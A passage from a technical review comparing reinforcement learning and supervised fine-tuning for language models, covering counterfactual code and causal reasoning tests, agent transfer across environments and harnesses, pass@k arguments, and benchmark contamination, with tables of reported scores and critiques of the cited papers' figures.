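Vashishtha and colleagues wrote both kinds of question about the same programs. They report that accuracy falls by 25–40% on the counterfactual version, even for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The fall must vary more widely than this between types of program, because o4-mini answered 90.2% of the counterfactual questions correctly on one type, so its accuracy there can't have fallen by more than 9.8 points. It answered only 42.3% correctly when programs had three hidden numbers.

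They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on counterfactual questions about short programs with if-else branches, like the one above. For SFT, a larger reasoning model supplied worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded only complete sets of correct answers. The tests included longer programs, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with while-loops, which repeat a calculation until some condition fails. These are the shares of questions for which each model gave exactly the right set of answers, in per cent:

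| Size | Training | If-else (as in training) | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B | RL | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B | none | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B | SFT | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B | RL | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B | none | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
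| 7B | SFT | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B | RL | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on every unfamiliar type of program at every size. This is strong evidence because both methods started from the same untuned models and produced models that reason before answering.

The abstract reports that SFT lowers accuracy on out-of-domain tasks. For code, it did so only on while-loops, by 0.5 points for the 3B model and 1.2 for the 7B model. SFT improved every other score in the table, so its gains also transferred, though less well than RL's.

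Some of the gains on longer programs come from learning to list every possible answer. The paper also gives a score with partial credit for incomplete sets of answers. By that measure, reinforcement learning improved the 7B model by 20 points on longer programs rather than 30, and SFT improved it by 6.5 points rather than 13.5. With three hidden numbers, the gain from reinforcement learning is about 18 points by either measure.

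Even after reinforcement learning, the 7B model failed on more than 90% of loop problems. The reasoning model that supplied the SFT solutions got 63.1% right, but training smaller models on its solutions to if-else problems did not enable them to handle loops.

Vashishtha and colleagues also tested whether training on code helped with word problems that have a hidden quantity. For example, if ten trays of food at $8 each cost $95, including an unknown fixed fee, the model might have to work out what twelve trays would have cost. The fee must be $15, so the answer is $111. Reinforcement learning improved performance on such problems at all three model sizes, with larger gains for larger models, whereas SFT did not transfer.

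To find out what had changed, the researchers had o4-mini rate each model's strategy and calculations separately. After reinforcement learning, the models received the highest strategy ratings on every type of program, but their calculation ratings dropped sharply on programs with loops or multiple hidden numbers. Models trained by SFT were more likely to abandon the three steps on unfamiliar programs, for example by assuming a convenient value for the hidden number. The strategy ratings need some caution because the researchers count trying every possible hidden value as a failure, even though trying all nine values of r would be a good method for the program above.

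### Three levels of causal question

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared three kinds of question. A barometer shows the difference between them:

- **Association:** If the barometer reads low, how likely is a storm?
- **Intervention:** If someone forces the needle down, how likely is a storm?
- **Counterfactual:** Given that the barometer read low and a ship stayed in harbour, how likely is it that the ship would have sunk if it had sailed?

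Their questions are about abstract networks of ten variables, each either 0 or 1. The prompt lists which variables affect which others, with all the probabilities, and the model has to calculate a new probability to within 0.01. They used 8,000 training questions for each level. They left out test questions where the observation or change made no measurable difference to the answer, since a model could get these right while ignoring the observation or change.

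These are the scores, in per cent, for models trained and tested on the same level. The untuned models and those trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning, but the SFT models were trained to answer immediately.

| Size | Training | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | none | 7.2 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| 3B | SFT | 36.0 | 56.4 | 10.7 |
| 3B | RL | 26.3 | 50.0 | 7.0 |
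| 7B | none | 18.6 | 51.0 | 7.3 |
| 7B | SFT | 40.4 | 58.2 | 15.3 |
| 7B | RL | 57.4 | 90.4 | 13.6 |
| 32B | none | 58.7 | 89.4 | 11.0 |
| 32B | SFT | 48.0 | 69.8 | 18.1 |
| 32B | RL | 78.0 | 97.4 | 16.4 |

At 7B and 32B, reinforcement learning did much better than SFT on association and intervention. But the untuned 32B model also beat the SFT version on both by reasoning before it answered, so much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage comes from reasoning.

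After reinforcement learning, the 3B model instead skipped step-by-step calculation in about 80% of a sample of its answers and just stated a probability. Its attempts at calculation had rarely succeeded before training, so they seldom earned rewards. Its score rose from 24% to 90% on the easiest intervention questions but fell from 10% to 9% on medium ones.

The larger models' gains carried over well between levels. A 7B model trained by reinforcement learning on association questions scored 87.5% on intervention questions, close to the 90.4% it scored when trained on intervention questions. With SFT on association questions, it scored 60.7%. At 7B and 32B, reinforcement learning beat SFT in all twelve combinations of different training and test levels. At 3B, the results were mixed.

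When models were trained on counterfactual questions, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on them than reinforcement learning, but by less than two points at 7B and 32B. With 712 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so leads this small could easily be chance. When Lu and colleagues included the questions they had left out, reinforcement learning led by about 15 points.

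Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning taught the models much about counterfactuals. The 7B model trained by reinforcement learning on association questions scored 14.7% on counterfactual questions, slightly more than the model trained on counterfactual questions. In the sample the researchers read, no model tried the standard method, which is to make a second copy of the network for the imagined case and give both copies the same hidden factors. Describing this method in the prompt didn't help.

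### Giving SFT the reasoning as well

To make the comparison fairer, Lu and colleagues had the untuned 7B model attempt each training question 32 times. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer and used them for SFT. These are the scores for the resulting model and the two earlier ones, in per cent:

| Training (7B) | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 40.4 | 58.2 | 15.3 |
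| SFT on its own correct reasoning | 40.4 | 75.8 | 10.3 |
| RL | 57.4 | 90.4 | 13.6 |

Adding reasoning to SFT closed about half of its gap with reinforcement learning on intervention and none of it on association. It also removed SFT's lead on counterfactuals. When the training and test levels differed, reinforcement learning beat SFT with reasoning in five of six combinations. The exception was training on intervention and testing on association, where SFT scored 42.1% and reinforcement learning 39.7%.

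Lu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning benefits from using fresh answers as the model improves. This is plausible, because a question that the untuned model never solves in 32 attempts contributes nothing to SFT, but reinforcement learning can return to it once the model is better. However, reinforcement learning also used many more answers. It generated 1.92 million over 7,500 training steps, with 8 questions per step and 32 answers to each, while SFT used only the correct answers from a set of 256,000.

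They also tried 790 much simpler counterfactual questions, about networks with three or four variables and no randomness in how causes produce effects. Training on the harder counterfactuals improved the 7B model's score on these by almost the same amount with either method. Reinforcement learning added 17.5 points, from 67.5% for the untuned model with reasoning to 84.9%, and answer-only SFT added 18.1 points, from 43.0% for the untuned model without reasoning to 61.1%. At 3B, reinforcement learning added 23.5 points and SFT only 1.6.

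### Which comparisons are fair?

The fairest comparisons use the same untuned model and the same questions for both methods, and let both trained models reason. Reinforcement learning did better in the two experiments that come closest to this, the tests on unfamiliar programs by Vashishtha and colleagues and the reasoning experiment by Lu and colleagues. The original card game and the main causal results exaggerate its advantage because they compare it with SFT on answers without reasoning. The large SFT gaps in Chen and colleagues' OPG experiments are also weak evidence, because SFT had harmed those models.

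SFT's success in Lin and colleagues' experiments probably depended on worked solutions from a model that had already mastered the task through reinforcement learning. The teacher in the study of programs had no such training. If this explains why the two studies' results differ, reinforcement learning is better at discovering a method that generalises, while SFT can teach that method to another model. Researchers could test this by training two teachers, only one of them by reinforcement learning on the task, and using equal numbers of correct solutions from each for SFT with varied rules.

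## Do agents trained in one environment work in another?

Most of the tests so far grade a single answer to a single question. An agent takes an action, sees what happens and chooses its next action, often many times before a scorer grades the result. Reinforcement learning makes agents much better in the environment where they train, even at tasks they could rarely do before. They improve much less in other environments, and some scores fall. However, one very large coding model also improved at using unfamiliar tools.

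### What an environment adds

WebShop is a simulated online shop. In one task, the agent must find slip-resistant men's loafers in size 11.5 for under $70. At each step, the agent receives a page of text, called an observation, and responds with an action, such as a search or a click, which leads to the next page. GRPO works here much as it does in mathematics, but it compares complete attempts at a task instead of single answers.

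A new environment can change what the observations look like, which actions are possible and what the agent needs to know about the world. *AgriManager* (2026) notes that most research on generalisation in reinforcement learning has kept the form of the observations and actions fixed.

Small weaknesses also add up over many turns. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a ten-step task 60% of the time. If an unfamiliar environment lowers the 95% to 90%, the agent will finish only 35% of the time. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that a mistake also changes what the agent sees next, which can lead to more mistakes.

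### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct in five text environments. They sorted the tasks into easy and hard ones by the untuned 7B model's average score over eight attempts, then trained agents on one group and tested them on both. These are the 7B model's scores on hard tasks, in per cent, averaged over eight attempts:

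| Environment | What the agent does | Untuned | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | buys a product that fits a description | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | answers questions using a search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | makes items by the rules of Minecraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| AlfWorld | does household chores | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
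| BabyAI | moves around a grid and handles objects | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks gave at least 93% of the benefit of training on hard ones in WebShop, AlfWorld and BabyAI, 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. Sorting tasks by the 7B model's results may make its starting score on the hard ones look slightly too low, because it was unlucky on some of them. But the 3B model, whose results weren't used for the sorting, gained even more on WebShop's hard tasks, rising from 10.6% to 75.3%.

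Transfer between levels of difficulty was much stronger here than in most of the mathematics experiments. One likely reason is that an agent has to learn how the environment works before it can do any task there, easy or hard. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B agent needed 4.2 turns per task on average, down from 10.8. The gains were smallest in SearchQA, where an agent can know how to use the search engine and still fail to find an obscure fact.

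Xi and colleagues also report that training on easy tasks before hard ones gave the best results in most cases. It gave the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, often by a small margin.

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach agents to learn from failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt at a task as independent. In their method, a Qwen3-4B agent had up to three attempts in a row, and after each failure it wrote notes on what went wrong and what to try next. The algorithm gave earlier attempts some credit for later success, so a failed attempt could still earn a reward if it revealed something useful. The comparison agent, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, used the same total number of attempts.

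Two kinds of agent were trained on small boards in two games, Sokoban with two boxes and MineSweeper with three hidden mines, then tested with more boxes or mines. Both did worse as the boards got harder. On the hardest boards, the agent trained to learn from failure scored higher than the other by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

But the agent trained with this method had already led the ordinary one by 12 and 19 points on boards like those in training, when both had three attempts. If the harder tests used the same measure, the lead shrank, so the method raised the agent's scores without making its skill hold up better on harder tests. The lead also depended on having several attempts. On the first attempt, the two agents were about equal in Sokoban, and the ordinary one was 8 points ahead in MineSweeper.

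In AlfWorld, the agents practised four kinds of chore, including heating and cleaning objects, and were then tested on two new kinds, cooling an object and putting away two objects. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score for cooling from 42.8% to 58.1% and the score for putting away two objects from 21.2% to 36.0%. With three attempts and notes, the trained agent reached 81.0% and 50.2%. Both methods therefore generalised to new chores, although the rooms and most of the commands were familiar.

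### Moving to another environment

Xi and colleagues then tested each agent in the four environments where it had not trained. These are the 7B model's changes from its untuned scores, in percentage points, with brackets where the training and test environments were the same:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | (+57.9) | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
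| SearchQA | +18.5 | (+14.9) | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | (+47.3) | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | (+65.4) | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | (+21.8) | −3.2 |
| *Untuned score* | *28.6%* | *31.2%* | *33.6%* | *26.6%* | *67.0%* | |

The 7B agents gained an average of 41 points in the environments where they had trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3B agents, the averages were 51 and 3.3. Most of the 7B agents' gain in other environments came from BabyAI, where all four agents trained elsewhere improved. Without BabyAI, the average falls from 3.4 to 1.7 points.

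The tests had between 90 and 400 tasks, and the paper describes no repeated training runs, so most of the changes of a few points could be chance. The two largest changes, both in WebShop, are too big to be chance. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, and training in BabyAI lowered it from 28.6% to 10.3%.

### Do the proposed causes fit?

Xi and colleagues say training in SearchQA helped because both environments require the agent to search. In one example, the untuned model pasted the whole request into the shop's search box and got irrelevant products. The agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and chose the right item.

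They blame the loss from BabyAI on the list of available actions it gives at every step. The agent may learn to pick from this list instead of working out what it can do, and WebShop gives no such list in their tests. However, the 3B model also trained in BabyAI with these lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%, while its AlfWorld score fell from 13.2% to 4.5%. Relying on the list may be part of the explanation, but it can't be enough on its own. Testing the 7B agent in WebShop with a list of actions would show how much the list matters.

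They also suggest that few agents improved in AlfWorld and SearchQA because both environments accept only exact commands and give little feedback. AlfWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent can't tell what it did wrong. But Xi and colleagues describe TextCraft and AlfWorld identically on all five features they compare, including strict commands and a reward only for complete success. All eight agents trained elsewhere improved in TextCraft, whereas only three did in AlfWorld. The wording of the error messages could still explain the difference, but the five features don't predict it.

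### Training in several environments

If skills transfer poorly, developers can train an agent in every environment where they expect to use it. Xi and colleagues trained agents with 7 billion parameters in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The agents forgot little during the second stage, when their scores in the first environment fell by 2 points on average and 9 at most.

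Training in one environment first did not usually help agents in the second, though. Xi and colleagues write that these agents matched or exceeded agents trained only in the second environment, but their final scores were higher in 5 of the 20 cases and 2.3 points lower on average. In the worst case, an agent trained in AlfWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6% in BabyAI, compared with 88.8% for an agent trained only in BabyAI.

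The order of training also affected the other environments. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% in TextCraft, but the reverse order gave 25.0%, below the untuned model's 33.6%. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI worked better because it gives more help, so the training went from easy to hard. Even in that order, the agent scored slightly below the untuned model in AlfWorld.

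Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing their tasks together. This is useful for developers, but we can learn little from it about generalisation, because the agents had practised in every test environment. The *RLVE* experiments are better evidence that variety helps with unseen problems, because they kept 50 environments out of training and used them for testing.

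Training on one environment after another also requires an agent that succeeds often enough to learn. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used five games built from symbols and numbers, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Reinforcement learning on each game in turn raised the average score only from 0.19 to 0.37 out of 1. Forgetting wasn't the main problem, since a 3B model trained on Sudoku alone still solved only 6% of the puzzles. When small neural networks first learned the games and supplied examples for SFT, the same sequence of reinforcement learning produced an average of 0.91.

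### What makes a good training environment?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, 2026) looked for features that predict how well an agent keeps its abilities in other environments. They used WebShop, AlfWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

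The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second had SFT on examples from WebShop, AlfWorld and SciWorld. These are the results for the second model, where the average change elsewhere is calculated from its scores in the other three environments:

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per task | Gain there (points) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
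|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| AlfWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that agents keep more of their abilities if the training environment gives them more information to process and requires more planning. They measured information by the length of observations and planning by the number of steps, counting each failure as 50 steps. Resemblance to the real world mattered less. For example, AlfWorld and SciWorld both involve handling everyday objects, but training in AlfWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0%.

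With four environments, many other features could fit the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". For example, the AlfWorld agent had the largest gain and the largest losses, so perhaps learning more in one environment causes larger losses in others. They tested this by training the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its gain rose to 68.4 points, more than the AlfWorld agent's, but its average loss in other environments was 4.7 points, still less than the AlfWorld agent's 6.7. This suggests that the size of the gain doesn't fully explain the losses.

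All 12 scores behind the last column fell, whereas most of the agents in Xi and colleagues' study improved slightly in other environments. The choice of starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The first starting model scored 34.4% on WebShop after 20 steps of training there, and its score fell to about 15% after training in AlfWorld or Sokoban. The drop therefore reflects forgetting of recent training rather than a failure to transfer skills to an unseen environment. Xi and colleagues' agents forgot much less, perhaps because they had trained until their scores levelled off.

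To test their claim about information directly, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. In AlfWorld, such text might mention that the wall is blue. Out of 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The scores in the training environment changed by 4 points at most. (For the first starting model, the paper reports relative improvements of 33–43%, but its own formula and scores give 20–30%.)

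The method seems useful, but it doesn't prove that the amount of information is what matters. Random additions also make the observations more varied, and variety alone may teach an agent to ignore irrelevant details. Adding the same long passage every time would separate the two explanations. Also, one of the suggested additions for AlfWorld is a screen showing a WebShop page, which would give the agent some exposure to a test environment.

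### Earlier training and step-by-step thinking

Liu and colleagues found that SFT before reinforcement learning helped protect an agent's performance in every environment that the SFT examples covered. After training in Sokoban, the model without SFT fell from 34.4% to 15.0% on WebShop, while the model with SFT fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Many of the SFT examples were the model's own attempts, including failures, so seeing how an environment responds may be enough to help.

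The SFT examples did not cover Sokoban. Without SFT, training in AlfWorld or WebShop raised the Sokoban score slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0% and 12.8% respectively. With SFT, the same training lowered the score from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0% respectively. SFT may therefore make it easier for a model to lose abilities that the SFT examples don't cover, but this conclusion rests on one environment and a few percentage points.

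Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that gave their actions without first writing out their reasoning. These agents sometimes did better in the training environment but usually did worse in others. When trained in Sokoban, the model with SFT gained 60.7 points there without reasoning and 35.7 with it. When trained in AlfWorld, the agent scored 1.0% in WebShop without reasoning and 30.5% with it.

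Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning keeps an agent from relying on shortcuts that work only in the training environment. That is plausible, but they give no scores for the starting models without reasoning, so some of the difference may come from the lack of reasoning during the test rather than from what the agent learned. The paper also reports some losses in success rate of more than 200%, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%. For the Sokoban agent with SFT, the loss calculated from the scores is 36%, not 216.5%.

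### Unfamiliar tools

Agents that use software tools face a similar problem when the tools change. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT or reinforcement learning (GRPO) on simple calculations and questions about places, then changed one thing at a time. They gave tools random names, made a tool return nothing, or changed a tool's rule so that it multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Both kinds of agent did worse. SFT agents relied more on familiar names, while agents trained by reinforcement learning paid more attention to what the tools did. But the latter often failed to recognise when a task was impossible, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the reward.

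How well a coding agent works in a new environment depends a lot on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs its commands. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that training with a single harness ties a model to that harness's format, so more of its commands become unreadable when the format changes. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers therefore train with several harnesses.

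Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on attempts collected through four harnesses, using two ways of comparing rewards. Compared with the same model after SFT, reinforcement learning added 0.48 or 0.77 points with the training harnesses, depending on how rewards were compared. With an unfamiliar harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither significant. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the training had produced almost no gain to transfer. The choice of harness affected success far more than reinforcement learning did, with averages ranging from 2.1% with one training harness to 9.3% with another.

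An agent's skill sometimes depends partly on its harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed the tools in the harness along with the model during reinforcement learning. Removing the new tools afterwards, without changing the model, lowered pass@1 by up to 7.7 points.

The strongest positive result comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 coding tasks with one simple harness. They then used six outside benchmarks, none of which shared tasks with the training set:

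| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | similar to training | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | similar to training | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | unfamiliar | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | similar to training | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | similar to training | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | unfamiliar | 5.0 | 25.0 |

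Every score rose, and the combined improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. It remains significant on benchmarks released after the training tasks were collected. The gains extended to problems unlike those in training, such as adding new features to 91 software projects (DeepSWE) and building complete systems that can take many hours (SWE-Marathon).

Individual results are less certain because Mehta and colleagues ran each test once, and the gain on SWE-Marathon was from one solved task to five. They also work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

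The untuned model may already have been unusually close to success. Its typical failed attempt at a DeepSWE task still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues think training mainly taught it to meet every requirement and check its work, habits that should help with any harness. The smaller agents in Xi and colleagues' study had to learn how each environment worked, and much of that knowledge would be useless elsewhere.

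Each benchmark used only one harness, so these results can't show how much of the gain is lost when the harness is unfamiliar. Running both versions of the model on the same tasks, with familiar and unfamiliar harnesses, would measure this directly.

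## Why might training raise a score without giving a skill that transfers?

Whether a gain transfers, as Kimi K2.7 Code's did, seems to depend on what the training changed.

Training may have only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. The test problems may have been in its earlier training text, or the researchers may have mismeasured its score before training. The reward may have encouraged shortcuts, or the training may have changed which of its existing habits the model shows in one setting. These explanations are compatible. The first has the most evidence, although its strongest form is probably wrong.

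### Making existing answers more likely

Suppose an untuned model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on A and lowers it to zero on B. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untuned model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the number c that are right, and estimate

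pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and untuned models in this way on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untuned models caught up and usually overtook them.

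They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. These are the GRPO results, in per cent:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
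| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the untuned model sets the limit on what a trained model can solve. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 at least once, and the untuned model solved the same 19 and four more. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But they can't explain all of it, because the same pattern appears in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

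The table also shows a failure to generalise in pass@1. After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones. By step 450, the model had gone through the training set nearly 29 times. The OPG experiments used only five passes, which may be why they found such small gaps.

### What does a falling pass@256 show?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. Suppose the model gets one of eight answers to a problem right in training. If its true success rate is 1/8, its pass@256 on that problem is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't meaningfully raise that figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, and the model may then stop solving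 other problems that it solved only rarely.

One correct answer in eight attempts doesn't prove that the model's success rate is near 1/8. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will get at least one of eight answers right about 4% of the time, and its chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 72%. Still, the argument must hold for most problems that the model solves at least once.

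Their experiments support it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks hardly changed between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data (37.3% to 37.7%), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the untuned model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these problems, but these experiments gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which presumably made them less likely even without a right answer for comparison.

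Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that training made some problems solvable that the untuned model had failed in all 256 attempts, but made a larger number unsolvable. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Sampling another 256 answers per problem from the untuned model would show how many problems become "solvable" without training.

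The number of answers in a group matters too. Suppose a model solves a problem in 50% of its attempts, 48% by a common method and 2% by an unusual one. GRPO will strengthen the common method at the expense of the unusual one if a group contains both right and wrong answers but none that use the unusual method. Plyusov and colleagues' formula gives the probability of this as 48% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight and 52% for groups of 32. The common choice of eight is a bad one in this example, because very small groups are often all right or all wrong, so the model learns nothing from them, and large groups usually include the unusual method.

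Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to groups of sampled answers in which many were right. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this raised the average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% under ordinary GRPO to 70.3%. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from details of the algorithm that developers can change.

Pass@256 doesn't always fall. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 stages of its reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, its first-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They concluded that the model already had the knowledge, which is reasonable given how high its pass@256 was at the start. But pass@256 can't settle whether training adds anything new if a fall and a rise both count as evidence that it doesn't.

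The Manufactoria puzzles are the best evidence that training can take a model beyond what it could do untuned, since training that began with partial credit took a model from solving none of them to solving nearly all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its starting limits. Ordinary RLVR on a fixed set of problems probably does mostly make a model succeed more often at what it could already sometimes do, but this results from how developers train and is not an inherent limit of training.

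Making existing answers more likely can improve a model broadly, since a model that learns to check its work will do better on many kinds of task. The explanation predicts poor transfer only where the other tasks need a method that the untuned model hardly ever uses. Researchers could test this by measuring the untuned model's pass@k on the out-of-domain problems. If the explanation is right, most of the trained model's new successes should be on problems that the untuned model sometimes solved.

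### Test problems in the earlier training text

A model can also do well on a benchmark by remembering it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they completed the rest word for word. These are the shares they completed exactly, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
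| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. This is very strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had seen many of the older problems. It also makes the pass@k results in this debate harder to interpret, because an untuned model may get a problem right in one of 256 attempts by remembering the answer.

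Showing that contamination causes the gains from reinforcement learning is harder. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same random rewards did not help Llama or OLMo models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain this result. If Qwen had memorised the answers, almost any training might make it produce them more often.

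As a control, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping another 300 of each length for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and by the end its typical reward was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untuned model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

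The researchers concluded that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. But the control differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Its answers have many decimal places, so they had to give partial credit for close answers instead of the usual reward of 1 or 0. Long calculations also leave less room to improve by choosing a better method. Random rewards might have failed on the control even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

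Results from a newer, ordinary test give some support to their view. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model's training text, Shao and colleagues' substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each test has only 30 problems, and the 2025 problems may have been harder for the model.

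If a gain comes from contamination, it should shrink on new problems and when the numbers in old problems change. In *VAR-MATH*, DAPO's gains over Qwen2.5-32B hardly shrank when the numbers changed, so remembered answers can't explain most of those gains.

### Untuned scores that are too low

Shao and colleagues tried several other substitutes for correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and these were its gains:

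| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untuned model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

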